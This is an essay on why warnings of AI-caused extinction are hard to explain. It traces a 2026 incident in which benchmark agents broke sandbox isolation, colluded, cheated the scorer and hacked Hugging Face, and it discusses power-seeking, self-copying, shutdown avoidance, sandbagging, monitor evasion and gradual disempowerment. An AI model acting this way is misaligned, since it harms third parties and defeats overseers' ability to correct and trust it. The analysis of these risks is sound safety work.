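# Why it is hard to explain how an AI system that hacks without permission could lead to human extinction

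## The warnings of September 2026 and what they claimed

Some of the researchers who build artificial intelligence believe that it could one day cause human extinction, and in September 2026 this belief reached a mass audience. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in a thread on the social network X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then at Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from huge amounts of text, images and code. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that those who build the technology "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that the thread drew over 110 million views within days, and Kleine Zeitung's *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder* (2026)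 later put the count at 171 million.

The next day his colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making an AI system's behaviour match what people intend), publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%, though he said the risk from the models available today is low. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* points out that the 10% figure was his own and not the company's. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

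The argument was old. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least five departures over safety or mass statements from the leading laboratories since 2023, including Coxon's, and notes that more senior people had said much the same. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risk. Jan Leike's resignation post at OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's at Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, guesses that Coxon's went so much further because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, which gave people a concrete example, and because the public was already worried about jobs and data centres.

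Politicians responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. People in the industry disagreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia admired Coxon's courage but condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into, compared asking Coxon about extinction to asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change. Others saw Hubinger's post as a communications blunder or as fear marketing.

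The audience got no account of how the extinction would come about. According to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), Coxon told CBS News that a super advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", which describes an ability but not a mechanism. Forlini found his thread vague, with no proof and no examples that the public or a regulator could act on. After the open statements on extinction risk in 2023, a commentary in Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"* similarly objected that one of them listed dangers without outlining a specific pathway from any of them to extinction.

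Coxon accepted the criticism. "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," he wrote later that month, adding that he needed to "work on" this, according to *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. AI systems had already entered other people's computers without permission, and researchers who knew such systems well thought that later systems might kill everyone. Why is it so hard to explain how one could lead to the other?

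Scenarios do exist. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, wrote out a set of them in which all or almost all humans die, hoping to win public support for prevention. The Associated Press story goes through several of the better-known ones, and it is instructive to read them with July's break-in in mind:

- In the bioweapon scenario, people plan and carry out the attack, with AI as their tool.
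- In the nuclear scenario, people are again the main danger, although researchers at the RAND Corporation allow that AI systems gaining unauthorised access to weapons systems could change this.
- In the scenario where a swarm of AI agents takes over the internet, the damage runs to billions of dollars and some lives, which is well short of extinction.
- The scenario in which the AI itself ends humanity is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, about a machine that turns the Earth into paper-clip factories.

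So a reader who starts from a real hack and wants to arrive at extinction finds little in the list that joins the two.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents through ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skill. Each agent was in a separate sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep it away from other agents and outside systems. The agents nonetheless found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared board that nobody had approved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they had a general way of cheating on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that developers share with one another.

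*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Two of the investigators work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one works at the safety group Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises and concluded that the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked. This conclusion is tentative, because they reconstructed events from records in a short time. On their reading, Hugging Face was an obstacle to understanding the test better, and the agents had no hostility towards it of the kind a film might portray.

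The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them that day.

Coxon called events like this one "warning shots", but made clear that they were not the danger he had resigned over. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. He said the worst that current models can do is "maybe hack into something" and perhaps damage infrastructure, because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people on the scale that extinction would take. The incident is evidence of how AI agents sometimes behave, but a listener who knows only about the incident is missing the forecast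 in the warning, which concerns what the same sort of behaviour would lead to in much more capable systems.

### The basic terms

The events of July illustrate most of the terms used in the debate. An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line; each of the 1,200 was one. An *unauthorised action* is something an AI agent does without its operators' permission, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. *Misalignment* is a mismatch, not necessarily malicious, between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. OpenAI wanted a fair measure of its agents' skill, but the agents tried to get the scorer to accept a cheat.

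*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down AI systems whose actions matter to them. July's incident fell short of this because OpenAI could still act against the agents once it knew about them. A clear example of loss of control would be a system that had copied itself onto computers around the world and kept running no matter what its makers did. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown.

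The forecast part of the argument uses terms that the events of July do not illustrate. A *superintelligence* would be something like a single system that was better than the best virologists, programmers and negotiators at their own work. *Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A model designs a successor that is better at the job, the successor designs the next one, and so on. Researchers consider this the most likely way for AI abilities to advance faster than people can supervise them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on 6 September that internal results had made him more confident that the current pace of progress could extend into recursive self-improvement.

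An *existential catastrophe* is either human extinction or *disempowerment*, in which humanity survives but permanently loses power over its own future. Disempowerment could happen without anyone dying. For example, AI systems might run the economy, the armies and the courts while people live in reasonable comfort but can never change the arrangement by voting or striking.

Three more terms concern the audience. *Present harms* are AI harms that people already experience or expect soon, such as lost jobs or harm to children. *Framing* is the choice of which aspect of an issue to put first. Coxon's opening post began with reckless companies and the race to superintelligence, though he could have begun with the break-in. *Salience* is how important people consider an issue relative to others, not what they believe about it. For example, a voter might accept Hubinger's 10% figure and still choose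 a candidate based on electricity prices.

### What "doom" covers

Researchers often express their worry as a *p(doom)*, a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. In practice they do not all mean the same event by it. As Axios explains, some mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. (A collapse from which people later recovered would not be an existential catastrophe on the definition above, so some of these estimates cover more than the definition does.)

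The September statements also use the wider meaning. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who backed Coxon, wrote of "human extinction" or "similarly bad" outcomes in a post reproduced in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, expected that superintelligence without better alignment would lead to a permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die". He was predicting disempowerment, with mass death as a possible result. Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that things could be "out of control already" by the end of the following year, which is a date for losing control rather than for extinction.

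The distinction is easily lost. One of the Axios pieces gives Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% as the chance of human extinction, while Lichtenberg's article gives it as the chance of "AI-driven catastrophe". Amodei's 25% is for things going "really, really badly". Side by side in a news story, these figures look like estimates of the same thing. Listeners also have some reason to hear only extinction, because the two most quoted sentences of the month, Coxon's and Hubinger's, were both about killing everyone.

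This makes the argument harder to explain. A person who hears "extinction" will ask what could kill eight billion people, including those in remote places. July's events are much more relevant to the question that "disempowerment" raises, which is how people could lose control of the systems they run. Part of the difficulty may come from using evidence about the second question to answer the first.

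### How 10% sounds inside a laboratory and outside it

The probabilities also make the warnings harder to explain. According to Axios, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand within a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but almost nobody outside would accept such a risk from a drug, a nuclear reactor or a plane. Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety saying before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not yet know how to make it safe.

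This translation fairly keeps Hubinger's distinction between current models, which he thinks are low in risk, and future ones, as well as his admission that there is no plan. But it misleads readers about where the number comes from. An aircraft maker can draw on test results and the record of many flights, but there is no such record for superintelligences. Hinton, presumably including himself, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". The wide range of estimates supports his point: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk around 20%, and Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, thinks AI doom much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Marcus Williams, who monitors agents at OpenAI, gave 70% if governments and laboratories do nothing.

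Outsiders noticed the estimates. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* asks where they come from and likens the habit of producing them to a late-night session in a student dormitory. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* ranks Hubinger's figure, in its subheading, just below the New York Jets' chances of reaching the playoffs. These reactions, and the alarm that the Boeing comparison describes, come from taking the number in two different ways. Some readers take it as a safety finding and want to know why anyone is still building the technology, while others see that no calculation lies behind it and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

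The second conclusion does not follow. If the head of safety said "I cannot calculate it, but my guess is one in ten", few passengers would feel better about boarding. But they would be entitled to ask what the guess was based on, and they could not learn that from the percentage alone. The reasons have to come from an account of the steps, which Coxon found so hard to give.

### Four views of the difficulty

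People disagree about why this danger is hard to explain. One view is that people judge a danger by whether they have met it or can picture it, and nobody has met a machine that outthinks every human. Another is that it is a mistake to demand a scenario, since one can expect to lose to a far stronger opponent without foreseeing the moves. CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* calls this kind of answer an annoying catch-22. A third view is that people lack a real example and will believe the warning only after an incident they cannot dismiss. That is why one of the METR investigators, in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, took July's attack so seriously as a warning shot and feared that it might be the last. Finally, the argument itself may be incomplete, and explaining it better won't help if nobody has shown that the steps lead to extinction. Marcus (2026), in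 *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, finds some of what Coxon says true and some of it speculative.

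## The steps between an unauthorised hack and a global catastrophe

The argument that leads from July's break-in to a catastrophe is a chain of separate claims, and few people have written the whole of it down. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, observed that warnings of extinction were mostly vague and lacked concrete steps from what AI systems can do now to a state in which they threaten humanity. Some researchers have tried to supply the steps. Put together, their accounts give a chain like this:

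1. An AI agent breaks a rule because that helps with its task.
2. The tendency persists in more capable systems.
3. Those systems gain resources and resist correction.
4. People fail to notice them, or fail to stop them.
5. Power over computers becomes power over the physical world.
6. The harm becomes global and permanent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that each step needs its own evidence, because evidence for one does not automatically support the next. July's events are good evidence for the early steps but have little bearing on the final ones.

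The danger from people misusing AI is much quicker to explain. Chin's model of the bioweapon route has three stages: an AI model with the relevant knowledge, the release of a weapon, and mass injury and death. A person supplies the motive and does the physical work. When the danger comes from the AI system itself, the explanation has to account for the system's motive and for how the physical work gets done, and most of the six steps do this.

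### An agent breaks a rule because that helps with its task

This has happened outside a laboratory. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because it stood between them and the scoring method they were trying to understand. In September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the incident had combined three conditions researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

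An agent can end up with the wrong goal because developers train it by rewarding outputs that score well on some measure, rather than writing the goal in line by line. The agent may learn to pursue something slightly different from what they wanted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no more accurate. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

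Both of these are harmless, and neither system broke a rule. Problems arise when an agent would have to break a rule to get what it has learned to pursue. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some then disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and later made false statements about it. Such an instruction encourages this behaviour, so July's events are better evidence.

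These incidents are not evidence of an unstoppable agent. The UN panel's default interpretation was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its more serious concern was that today's training can produce agents that have goals nobody gave them, knowingly break safety rules, and then hide it.

### Why a software bug is a poor comparison

Many listeners will think an unauthorised hack is a bug that engineers will find and fix. Suppose a payroll program rounds every salary down to the nearest pound. Once an engineer corrects the faulty line, the program pays the right amounts from then on. The program has no goal of lowering salaries, so it will not look for another way to do it.

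If an agent with a misaligned goal is pursuing a high score and its developers block one shortcut, it might look for another, because any shortcut it can find will serve the goal equally well. The UN panel's brief, quoted at length in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, distinguishes this problem from a lack of competence. Developers can often help a system that gives wrong answers through ignorance or misunderstanding by making it more competent, but when a capable system is working towards the wrong goal, better planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour.

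Some experimental evidence supports this. Bengio and colleagues report that early attempts to stop models evading oversight reduced the behaviour without eliminating it, and that penalising it can instead produce outputs that evade the monitoring. This can happen without any resentment or cunning, because training that punishes only detected cheating favours cheating that goes undetected.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) makes a similar comparison with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but "isn't *trying*" to spread. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in safety engineering in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They say traditional methods of analysing hazards work best when a failure comes from a broken part in a system that does not learn or adapt. They recommend analysing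 how people and machines control the system as a whole, because a system can become dangerous even when every component behaves as intended.

But the comparison only shows that a fix might fail. Developers can also retrain an agent, take away its access or switch it off. If retraining changes the agent's goal, the agent will no longer adapt to pursue the old one.

### The tendency persists in more capable systems

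This step is an inference. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit their training feedback, because they discover more of the unwanted behaviours that it mistakenly rewards. But they conclude that there isn't enough evidence to determine whether today's tendencies would scale up to a loss of control. Carlsmith is somewhat hopeful, and thinks it plausible that developers could make a lot of progress by selecting very strongly, during training, against any visible attempt to gain power.

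Testing may not settle the question, since leading models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning before answering that the task might be a test, and it considered performing badly on purpose so that it would be released. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence when the model can tell a test from real use.

### Gaining resources and resisting correction

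Carlsmith argues that power is useful for many different objectives. An agent trying to prove a difficult theorem would get further with more computers, and would not finish if somebody switched it off. So it could have a reason to acquire computing power and avoid being switched off, without valuing either for its own sake. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this could happen but point out that it does not follow for every capable system, because it depends on the system's objective and the constraints on it.

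Laboratory experiments have produced parts of this behaviour. In one study, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. According to Rudaw, the UN panel's preliminary report in July described AI systems that had overridden their safety instructions in laboratories to avoid being shut down.

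A system would need much more than this to keep itself running against opposition. In February, Bengio and colleagues found that models could not reliably complete some key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers. But their detailed results on such tasks come from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, which are now well behind the leading models.

### People fail to notice or stop it

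People have already failed to notice in time. OpenAI discovered its agents' part in the attack a week after it was over, and Common Dreams quotes the UN brief as finding simultaneous failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. But OpenAI then contained the agents. A global catastrophe would require a much worse failure, one that people could not correct even after they knew about it.

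Carlsmith doubts that this is inevitable. He expects serious failures to lead to corrections such as product recalls, new laws and perhaps bans on some kinds of system, much as nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in the US. He can imagine people containing a series of worsening incidents in which AI systems steal money or seize infrastructure.

He is more pessimistic about very rapid advances in capabilities, which would leave people little time to learn from mild failures before they faced severe ones. Competition makes this harder, because a developer that invests in safety may fall behind one that does not. A system with long-term objectives might also behave well long after its release, as long as misbehaving was not worth the risk of detection.

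Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the decisive moment could pass without anyone noticing. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* quotes him on the point at which people will lose control before they can learn how to keep it. According to Russell, most of the people he talks to say it has already passed. That is hearsay, but it explains how someone can believe both that present systems are controllable and that the situation is already desperate.

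### Physical power and permanent harm

From here on, the argument is mostly speculation. When Axios explained the danger, it went straight from a rogue system that copies itself and resists shutdown to one that develops biological or chemical weapons, without saying who would do the laboratory work.

Carlsmith suggests several ways an AI system could go from hacking to acting in the physical world. If it had money, it could pay people, including some willing to do illegal work, and it could deceive, persuade or blackmail others. It could act through a shell company or impersonate a human. It could also take over machinery that already runs without human labour, such as automated factories, drones and electrical grids, and there may be much more of this machinery by the time such systems exist. He admits that this list sounds like science fiction and stresses the obstacles. Large-scale manufacturing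 and research need infrastructure that people would notice, and a system's hacking skill matters only relative to the defences of its time. Some experts doubt that the step from hacking to physical action is possible at all.

An AI system might not have to seize all the power it would need to cause a catastrophe, because people may have already given it some. Bengio and colleagues describe how much the potential for damage depends on where people put AI systems and what they permit them to do. A customer service chatbot has few opportunities to do damage, but an agent that runs a power grid, or that has permission to move money and open accounts, already has some physical power.

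The harm from a hack would also have to become global and permanent. One of Carlsmith's thresholds is a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas. He considers the gap between that and the disempowerment of humanity very large, and extinction is further still. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument for extinction must explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

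The argument for expecting a permanent catastrophe depends on AI systems having a goal rather than a bug. If they had gained power to pursue a long-term objective, they would have a reason to stop people from taking it back. People rebuilding after an earthquake face no such opposition. The argument is plausible, but nobody has observed anything that tests it.

### What present systems can do

Bengio and colleagues judged that today's AI systems cannot cause a loss of control. They saw early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the levels required. A system would have to combine several of them, such as deceiving people, recognising a test and copying itself, over a long period in the real world, which the researchers judged to be beyond current systems. When models did show such behaviour, they usually failed in basic ways or were detected.

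The report appeared in February, and some of its evidence is now out of date. It says that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimating that it could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. That estimate is for success half the time, which is an easier standard than reliable completion, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours. Even so, the claim that agents fail at long tasks is much less reassuring than it was in February, and July's agents also kept going for days.

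The main conclusion nonetheless seems to have survived July, because Bengio and colleagues count only cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The UN panel uses a looser definition, under which it is enough that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. By that standard July's events look more serious. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but nor did it take the uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable. (Yoshua Bengio chaired the February report and co-chairs the panel, so these are not two fully independent assessments.)

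### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith broke a version of the chain into six premises about what would happen by 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
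| --- | --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
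| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So the product is about 5%, as he said. By May 2022 he had raised this estimate to more than 10%, and he had always called the numbers subjective and unstable.

The table helps locate a disagreement. If a reader is now certain that such systems will exist by 2070, replacing the 65% with 100% raises the total to only 7.9%. Carlsmith's later figure therefore suggests that he had also become more worried about at least one premise further down the table. Someone who took July's events as a sign that alignment is harder than it looked, and doubled the third premise to 80%, would get a total of 10.3%. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks the argument into claims that correspond closely to Carlsmith's premises.

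### Why the steps and routes are not independent

The calculation depends on the words "given the earlier premises", which are easy to overlook. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of four steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Someone who considers the steps one at a time will give each a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives about 6%. The right answer is about 33%, because all four steps happen about 66% of the time if alignment is hard and almost never if it is easy.

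Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, which avoids the error in principle. But he warns that people struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, so they may still give the later ones too low a probability. People are also reluctant to give any step a very high probability, so the answer depends on how many steps they divide the argument into. Six steps at 80% each give a combined probability of 26%, while three give 51%. However, an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong.

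The same catastrophe could also happen by another route. Carlsmith says that his total is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because some of them would not fit all his premises, and he would add a percentage point or two for these. Other routes can add much more than that. If there were three independent routes to catastrophe with a 10% chance each, the chance of avoiding all three would be 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe. Showing that one of the routes was impossible would only reduce this to 19%.

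Real routes are unlikely to be independent. If a single failure, such as the lack of any reliable method of alignment, would open all three routes or none, the total is just 10%. For example, Axios lists developing weapons, crippling infrastructure and concentrating power as things a rogue AI might do, but all three depend on the same AI having escaped control first. Counting them as separate routes would exaggerate the danger. Compared with independent causes, a shared cause makes it more likely that every step in a single chain happens, but less likely that at least one of several chains leads to catastrophe.

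### The gradual route

A catastrophe could also develop slowly, without starting from a hack. Barrett and colleagues distinguish a sudden loss of control, such as a powerful system breaking out of a laboratory, from one that takes years. For the slow kind, they cite 2025 work by Jan Kulveit and others on gradual disempowerment, in which society grows more dependent on AI systems. They also cite Atoosa Kasirzadeh on accumulative risk, in which threats and weaknesses caused by AI build up until some event sets off a collapse.

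Suppose a bank uses an AI system to assess loans, and at first an employee checks each decision. The system does well, so the employee starts checking only a sample, and after some years the bank no longer trains anyone to assess loans. Its competitors do the same because it is cheaper. The regulator, which now receives more reports than its staff can read, uses an AI system to read them. Nobody has broken a rule, and each step was probably sensible at the time. If armies, courts and ministries went the same way, people might eventually find they could no longer change how these institutions worked.

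Sienicki and Sienicki describe the gradual route as a separate chain of steps. People transfer important decisions to AI systems, their own influence declines, they lose every realistic means of regaining it, and the loss becomes permanent. Many of the steps in the sudden route are unnecessary here. The systems don't have to break rules or hide, and they don't have to seize physical power because people hand it to them. Human intervention still has to fail, but it could fail because of dependence and competition, without any machine resisting it.

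The argument depends mainly on whether people could take back the decisions they had delegated. The bank could start training loan officers again, at some expense, and Sienicki and Sienicki emphasise that delegation alone proves nothing while people keep the right to decide and have something to replace the AI system with. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more, but this figure measures use rather than delegation, since someone who asks a chatbot for advice can still ignore it. It is reasonable to infer that competition will push companies and governments to delegate more, but speculative to claim that they will be unable to reverse it.

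The February finding about present systems does not settle the question of the gradual route, because Bengio and colleagues limited that part of their report to AI systems that actively undermine control. July's break-in is also of little use here because it was unauthorised, while the gradual route consists of authorised actions.

This route is especially hard to describe to somebody who asks how it would happen. The bank in the example loses control through a series of budget decisions, not on any particular day. In Kasirzadeh's version, there may be a dramatic event at the end, such as a financial crash that nobody can stop. The crash would be in the news, but the explanation would lie in the years of gradual weakening before it. If people lose their influence without any crash, there may be no deaths to describe either.

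## The view that the obstacle is how people judge unfamiliar risks

Someone could follow every step from a hack to a global catastrophe and still not feel that it concerned them. One explanation is that people are bad at taking in this kind of danger, however well someone describes it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They think AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand rules that would prevent it, but they believe talking about extinction is a poor way to create that demand.

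Trippenbach and colleagues describe three psychological barriers. People avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with a danger they cannot relate to their own lives. As evidence that something is keeping the public from responding to warnings, they cite Google searches. Prominent researchers and executives had been warning about extinction since 2023, yet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI chatbots.

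They admit that searches are a rough measure, and they were writing ten months before Coxon's thread. The thread's enormous audience is consistent with their view, because they expect a bold message to attract attention at first and most people to dismiss it afterwards. More importantly, they admit that their use of the psychological theories is "inferential", since they had no experiments that tested these barriers on warnings about AI. Their argument therefore depends a lot on how good the original experiments were and how closely they resemble hearing such a warning.

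### Avoiding thoughts of death

The first barrier comes from terror management theory, according to which people protect themselves from the fear of death by holding on to their culture's values and to the feeling that they live up to them. If so, reminding people that they will die should make them defend those values more strongly.

Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues (1989), in *Evidence For Terror Management Theory*, tested how a reminder of death affected 22 municipal court judges. Each judge filled in a packet of questionnaires, supposedly for research on personality and bond decisions. Half of the judges also wrote about what would happen to them as they physically died and what emotions the thought aroused. All the judges then read the same case, of a woman accused of prostitution, and set a bond. Those who had written about death set an average bond of $455, and the others $50.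 In a second experiment, with students, the reminder had a reliable effect only on those who disapproved of prostitution, who set an average bond of $414 after the reminder and $78 without it.

These numbers measure how harshly people treat someone who breaks their moral rules. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that people minimise, avoid or reject information about death, but none of its six experiments measured that. The judges who had written about death did not report more anxiety than the others. If the effect carried over to AI, it could help a warning as easily as hurt it. After a reminder of death, a listener who already thinks it immoral to gamble with other people's lives might want harsher treatment for the companies doing it.

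There is also serious doubt about whether the effect exists. In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants tried to repeat a well-known experiment from 1994. In the original, Americans who had thought about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure developed with several of the original researchers, and the rest designed their own. Neither group found the effect. The overall difference was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the data are compatible with no effect or a small one.

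In defence of the theory, one of the original researchers said they would not have run the study when the laboratories collected their data, between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump. Three critics of the project also argued that under its published plan, as they read it, only laboratories with at least 40 participants in each condition should have counted. They found a significant effect when they applied this rule. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include, and most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect.

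Other teams have also failed to replicate mortality salience effects. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports an experiment with 101 people in Norway and another with 784 in the US. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023) reported several more failures in *A set of failed replications of the mortality salience effects*. Several hundred earlier studies had found such effects, but many of those studies were small, and journals are more likely to publish positive results.

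One part of the theory has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had people in 11 countries write about either their own death or dental pain, and then complete words with missing letters. Those who wrote about death were more likely than the others to form words related to death, such as completing "COFF_ _" as "coffin" rather than "coffee". So a message about extinction probably brings death to mind. The experiment did not test whether people then defend themselves against the thought, which is what the first barrier requires.

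It is easy to believe without a theory that people dislike talking about death. Most readers will know examples, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite research on families who avoid the subject during cancer care. But they make a much stronger claim when they call the avoidance universal and suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with the message. Without the terror management experiments, little supports that claim, and on the evidence I would drop this barrier first of the three.

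### Underestimating exponential growth

The second barrier has much better evidence and is closer to the question of how a hack could lead to extinction. Coxon's warning was about later models, so how urgent it sounds depends on how fast a listener expects AI to improve.

In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published an experiment in which students saw five yearly values of a pollution index. The values were 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and the students had to predict the index five years after the last one. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the right answer is about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half of the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

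In guesses like these, people extend a series that grows by a factor of *e*^*b* at each step as if the factor were about *e*^(*βb*), where *β* is the share of the exponent they account for. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* reports that *β* was typically below 0.2. In the pollution example *b* is 1, so a student with a *β* of 0.2 would act as though the index grew by a factor of 1.22 each year instead of 2.72. Starting from 148, that student would predict about 400 after five years. As the paper's title indicates, showing people a longer series does not improve their predictions, so a chart covering more years may not help.

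The same error could affect how people hear claims about AI. Suppose that in January AI agents can complete tasks that take a person one hour, that by May they can complete two-hour tasks, and that the length keeps doubling every four months. The length then grows eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. Someone who assumes linear growth will instead expect it to increase by one hour every four months.

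| | In May | One year later | Two years later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling every four months | 2 hours | 16 hours | 128 hours |
| Adding one hour every four months | 2 hours | 5 hours | 8 hours |
| Taking in a fifth of the exponent | 2 hours | 3 hours | 4.6 hours |

After two years, the straight-line guess is one working day, while the doubling gives more than three working weeks. The last row, which uses the students' kind of error with a *β* of 0.2, is lower still. A person who makes either mistake will think it absurd that AI systems could soon do long research projects on their own, although this follows from a trend they have accepted. Trippenbach and colleagues think this is why *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, felt unrealistic to the public.

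People can predict fast growth more accurately when it is described as a doubling time instead of a percentage. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked people to predict the spread of a disease. When they described the growth as 26% a day, 90% of the answers were biased, and the median guess was 15,000 cases when the right answer was about a million. When they described almost the same growth as a doubling every three days, the share of biased answers fell to 67% and the median guess rose to 256,000. So it is better to tell people that task length doubles every four months than that it grows by 19% a month, which is the same rate, though most of them will probably still guess too low.

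Warning people about the bias is less useful. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, most participants expected other people to underestimate the growth and then underestimated it themselves.

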